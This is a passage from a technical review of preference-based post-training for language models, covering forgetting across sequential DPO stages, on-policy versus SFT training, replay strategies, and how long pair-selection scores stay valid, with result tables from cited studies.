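Refreshing the reward model has the most direct evidence, and mixing in fixed-pool pairs has the least. Wolf and colleagues used their pooled data to train the reward model, not the policy. Pan and colleagues found that drawing 90% of rejected responses from a fixed pool and 10% from the model worked well, but they didn't repeat this over many rounds. Taking every chosen response from the pool seems to go too far. SPIN does this, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison it peaked at 8.9% on AlpacaEval 2, barely above its starting score of 8.7%. A smaller share of human-labelled pairs could still help, because those labels come from outside the loop.

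In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the self-judged Llama-3-8B model lost five points in its third round, which stopping early would have prevented. The test used to decide when to stop has to use a judge that didn't label the training pairs. It should also include tasks with known answers, since Oh and colleagues' collapsed policies kept winning according to the judge used to train them. Choosing the best checkpoint is also a best-of-$N$ selection. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the test has a random error of one point, the winner will look about 1.5 points better than it is, so its final score should come from a second test.

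## Do earlier preferences survive later rounds of training?

Developers often train a model for one goal at a time, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness, because preference data for different goals arrive at different times and retraining on everything is expensive. In this continual post-training, a later stage can undo part of what an earlier stage taught, which is called forgetting.

Forgetting of preferences can be measured in aggregate, by comparing the model's accuracy on held-out pairs for the old goal before and after the new stage, or pair by pair, by comparing margins. Accuracy can stay the same while margins change. If ten pairs go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, although the model has lost ten preferences. Accuracy also doesn't change if every margin halves, but a smaller change in the next stage can then reverse the preferences.

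### Four datasets, both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one goal and then on another, using four datasets and both orders for each. They updated only LoRA adapters, small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters as the model. The second stage started from the first stage's final model and also used it as the reference. For testing, they always used the original model as the reference, so that margins from different stages are on the same scale.

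Accuracy in this study is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, so 50% is the neutral level of the original model. The last column of the table uses a different margin, calculated without a reference model as the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The column gives the percentage of first-goal pairs where this margin grew during the second stage.

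| First goal, then second | Accuracy on first goal, after stage 1 / 2 | Implicit margin, after stage 1 / 2 | Pairs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1 / 55.4 | 0.73 / 0.23 | 39.3 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0 / 61.4 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 47.5 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1 / 80.1 | 4.05 / 3.78 | 60.9 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0 / 57.0 | 0.93 / 0.72 | 43.1 |
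| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3 / 57.4 | 0.62 / 1.23 | 51.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6 / 95.9 | 14.07 / 16.93 | 71.8 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1 / 87.8 | 8.20 / 15.11 | 80.8 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4 / 84.1 | 5.33 / 13.11 | 78.3 |

On HH-RLHF, earlier preferences partly survived later training. Training on harmlessness after helpfulness removed 69% of the average helpfulness margin, while the reverse order removed only 24% of the harmlessness margin. On UltraFeedback, nothing was lost on average, because much the same answers are preferred for instruction-following and honesty. After training on instruction-following alone, accuracy on the honesty pairs was 84.3%.

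Bhandari and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how compatible the goals are and how strong each training signal is. Each UltraFeedback stage also had more updates than each HH-RLHF stage (875 versus about 281), which may account for some of the difference in margins.

Neither accuracy nor margin is enough on its own, as two rows show. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by ten points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others in the average. On HelpSteer2, accuracy on verbosity fell by six points even though 60.9% of the pairs gained per-token margin. The responses in a verbosity pair tend to differ in length, and only the per-token margin is divided by length, so the two measures can easily move in opposite directions.

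These results come from one random seed. They also come from scoring fixed responses, so they don't show whether the model's own answers became less helpful. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online policies wrote better answers than offline ones even though they ranked the dataset's pairs less accurately.

### Which pairs lost the most?

Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the pairs for the first goal into quarters by their per-token margin after stage 1. The table shows the average change in that margin during stage 2 for four of the eight runs.

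| Run | Lowest margins | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

When a model was trained on HH-RLHF for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, margins shrank most on the pairs it had ranked most confidently. In the reverse order, the losses were small and fell mainly on the pairs with the lowest margins. The quarter of pairs with the highest margins changed more than any other quarter in six of the eight runs, but in five of those six its margins grew. One explanation is that a new stage partly scales all the margins by the same factor, which changes large margins more than small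 ones. For example, halving them takes 0.5 from a margin of 1 but only 0.05 from a margin of 0.1.

A model may not keep what it has learned once the training goal changes, so an easy pair that a selection rule discards as already learned in one stage could be worth replaying in the next. This is an inference, since Bhandari and colleagues did not replay any pairs, and their per-token margin differs from the implicit and external margins that most selection rules use.

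The pair that loses the most margin isn't always the one most likely to be reversed. A drop from 0.02 to −0.02 reverses a pair's order, while a larger drop from 0.40 to 0.31 does not. A sensible precaution is to store the easy pairs, test them after each stage, and train again on those whose margins approach zero.

Bhandari and colleagues looked for a direct conflict between the old and new goals by comparing their gradients during stage 2. The cosine between the two was between −0.007 and +0.028 in every run, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. The researchers conclude that the losses probably come from indirect drift, though they call this evidence suggestive.

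After harmlessness training alone, accuracy on the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs was 38.1%, well below the neutral 50%. After helpfulness training alone, accuracy on the harmlessness pairs was 41.1%. The two goals therefore conflict in practice, which gives some reason to doubt that a near-zero cosine between their gradients shows they are independent. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so two batches from the same goal might also have a cosine near zero. Measuring that cosine as a control would show how much the near-zero cosine between the two goals means.

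### Why might on-policy data cause less forgetting?

If later training doesn't directly reverse earlier training, the distance the model moves may matter more than the direction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They did dozens of runs with different settings so they could compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task.

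GRPO left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT lost much of them to reach the same accuracy. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. In Bhandari and colleagues' results, too, larger weight changes did not mean more forgetting. Their adapters moved by 16% in stage 2 on UltraFeedback, where there was no forgetting on average, and by 9% on HH-RLHF, where there was much.

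Sampling from the policy keeps the distance short. Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar wording 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the new model uses the usual wording 86% of the time and the unfamiliar one 14% of the time. Its divergence from the old model is $\ln(1/0.35)\approx1.05$. If training instead imitates a dataset that always uses the unfamiliar wording, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.0$. Both new models always answer correctly, but the one trained by imitation has moved almost three times as far from the old model.

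Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong samples gives the distribution closest to the old policy among those that are always right. Under further conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. The proof uses the divergence of the new policy from the old one, as in the example, but the reverse direction predicted forgetting best. The difference was small in the image classifier, where the two directions explained 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting.

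SFT can also keep a model close to the original without on-policy sampling. An image classifier trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues used preference pairs in only one part of their study, a comparison of four methods on the chemistry task: GRPO, imitation of the model's own correct answers, ordinary SFT, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. In the SimPO pairs, the chosen response came from the SFT data and the rejected one from an outside model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while the two methods that sampled from the model being trained caused far less. Making wrong answers less likely was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The comparison did not include on-policy pairs, so the evidence that they would help comes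 from experiments with rewards.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, concurrent work by Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement fine-tuning causes less forgetting than SFT, but attributed this to the negative examples instead of the on-policy sampling. The SimPO result counts against that explanation, at least when the negative examples come from another model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation between distance and forgetting (0.52 across models, methods and datasets), so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. It also found that SFT on answers from a GRPO-trained model reduced forgetting, which suggests that the data matter more than the algorithm.

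*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on-policy from expert demonstrations, without rewards or preference pairs. The model answers a prompt, and a second copy that also sees an expert's answer acts as the teacher. Training moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems from the prompt alone and all of them when it also saw the expert's answer. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

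A model that learned three skills in sequence this way kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to the next. The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion.

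For preference pairs, the closest evidence covers only how far training moves the model. Song and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples kept DPO closer to the reference model. *RL's Razor* would predict less forgetting as a result, but Song and colleagues tested only the summaries. Training on on-policy pairs can still move the model far from the reference, because DPO can keep widening the margin between two responses after the model ranks them correctly, and likelihood displacement can move probability to responses outside the pair. A direct test would repeat Bhandari and colleagues' two stages with pairs written by the current model.

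### What should later stages replay?

Replay mixes material from earlier training stages into later ones. The simplest approach is to store old pairs with their labels. These pairs need no new annotation, but Zhao and colleagues classify replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy data, since the current model didn't write them. Another approach is to store only the prompts and have the current model write new responses. Those responses need new labels, which could be expensive if people supplied the original ones.

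Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, store prompts and rank them by how the model's likelihoods changed while it learned them. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the log-probability of response $y$ after training on a task minus its log-probability before. Their score is

$$S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\rho(x,y^+)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y^-}\big[\rho(x,y^-)\big]\Big),$$

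where $y^+$ is a correct response written by the model after the task and $y^-$ is an incorrect one written before it. They prove that $2S$ is at least as large as the rise in the log-odds of a correct answer. If training takes a prompt from 20% correct to 80%, for example, that rise is 2.77 and $S$ is at least 1.39.

Up to a constant factor, $S$ is an average implicit margin, with the model from before the task as the reference. Ranking by $S$ therefore keeps the prompts with the widest margins, which a rule that favours hard pairs would discard. This gives some support to keeping easy pairs for rehearsal.

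The method, CoLiR (Contrastive Likelihood Replay), keeps only prompts on which the model gave at least one wrong answer at the start of the task and both right and wrong answers at the end. It stores the highest-scoring of these, up to 80. In later tasks, four to eight of the 32 prompts in each batch come from this store. The current model generates new answers to them, an automatic checker marks the answers, and a small KL penalty applies to these prompts only.

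Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across all five tasks after training on the last one.

| Prompts replayed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6 |
| Random choice | 66.6 |
| Largest gain in accuracy | 63.1 |
| Highest CoLiR score, without the filter | 60.8 |
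| Highest CoLiR score, with the filter | 69.4 |

Replaying random prompts recovered ten points, and ranking the prompts added fewer than three more. Most of the gain over training without replay came from one task, navigation, where final accuracy rose from 36% to 91%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, navigation rose from 3% to 95%, while the other four tasks together declined slightly. The evidence that replay can rescue a task from collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing which prompts to replay. The training also used right-or-wrong rewards, so it is unclear whether the same ranking would work for preference pairs.

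Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use the model's own earlier checkpoints and no data from old tasks. Their method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, has three steps:

1. Run ordinary SFT on the new task and save ten checkpoints along the way.
2. Have each checkpoint answer every training prompt.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model by SFT, taking a quarter of the targets from the dataset and the rest from the checkpoints at random.

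The table gives scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that none of the models trained on.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| SFT on the dataset | 42.3 | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| SFT on the original model's answers | 51.4 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Trajectory-Mixed Supervision | 65.4 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 66.7 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

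Trajectory-Mixed Supervision kept almost as much as GRPO and roughly matched SFT on the new tasks. Khan and colleagues attribute this to targets that stay close to what the model would write itself, and to checkpoints that together supply a wider range of valid answers than a single reference does. Closeness alone can't be enough, because training on the original model's own answers, which are the closest at the start, lost 15 to 29 points. Training on ten samples per prompt from the original model would help show how much variety contributes.

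This method only imitates and uses no rejected responses. Applying it to preferences needs some care, because *Temporal Self-Rewarding* uses an earlier model's responses as the rejected ones to keep the pairs distinct. That works when the goal stays the same, but if the earlier model had learned something worth keeping, such as a polite refusal, rejecting its responses could speed up forgetting. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, instead treats a well-retained output as the chosen response and a forgotten one as the rejected response, with the previous stage's model as the reference.

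With that reference, DPO also gives a replayed pair more weight as the model forgets it, from 0.50 at the start of the new stage to 0.95 if the implicit margin drops to −3. This correction works only for pairs still in the training data.

### How long does a selection score stay valid?

Methods that select pairs from a fixed pool usually score them once, but the policy changes with every update. Only some scores depend on the policy, and the amount of work needed to renew them is very different from that for the other scores.

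| Score | What makes it out of date | Cost of renewing it |
|---|---|---|
| External margin | A new goal or a new scorer | One pass of the scorer over the pool |
| Implicit margin | Any update to the policy, or a new reference model | One pass of the policy over the pool |
| Validation loss, as in Selective DPO | A new starting model or new data | Six training runs on half the pool |
| Influence on validation data | Any update, or new validation data | Ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model, or about five minutes with LossDiff-IRM |

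A gradient-based score describes one checkpoint and one target, so the ranking can change during training, as Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey covering pretraining and post-training. They advise checking stored rankings whenever the checkpoint or target changes. They also warn that a method that rescores often may look better only because it uses the model more, so comparisons should count that extra use.

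Rescoring the pool by implicit margin can take more computation than the training itself. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a pair takes roughly three times as much as scoring it. If a rule keeps 10% of the pool and the model trains on those pairs once, rescoring the whole pool takes more than three times as much computation as the training. If the rule keeps half, rescoring takes about two-thirds as much. When each stage uses the latest model as its reference, every implicit margin is zero at the start of the stage, so rescoring has to use an older reference model to tell the pairs apart.

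The evidence on whether rescoring is worthwhile is indirect. Gao and colleagues found that models learn the same pairs in much the same order, which suggests that a ranking by difficulty lasts longer than any cut-off. But their runs all had the same goal, while in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments the goal changed and many margins moved. If all the margins shrank or grew by the same factor, the old ranking would still hold, but a fixed threshold such as "drop every pair with a margin above 2" would select different pairs. Comparing each pair's rank before and after stage 2 would show whether the ranking held, and would require no further training.

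Three studies come close to testing this directly. Luo and colleagues scored each prompt once, at the end of its task, and the scores were still useful several tasks later, but they did not try rescoring the prompts. Deng and colleagues filtered the data in each of three rounds of iterative DPO, but every round had new pairs, so they never reused old scores. Jin and colleagues found no clear benefit from replacing their pairs on every pass, but replacing the pairs changed the responses as well as the scores, and the goal stayed the same.

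A direct test would hold the pool of pairs and the sequence of goals fixed. One run would select pairs for every stage using scores from the original model, another would rescore the pool before each stage, and a third would choose pairs at random. All three should use the same total computation, so the run with old scores can train for longer instead of rescoring. In practice, one can rescore a random sample of a few hundred pairs at the start of a stage and compare their new order with the old one. Rescoring the whole pool makes sense only if the order has changed substantially. Otherwise, the sample is enough to set a new cut-off.
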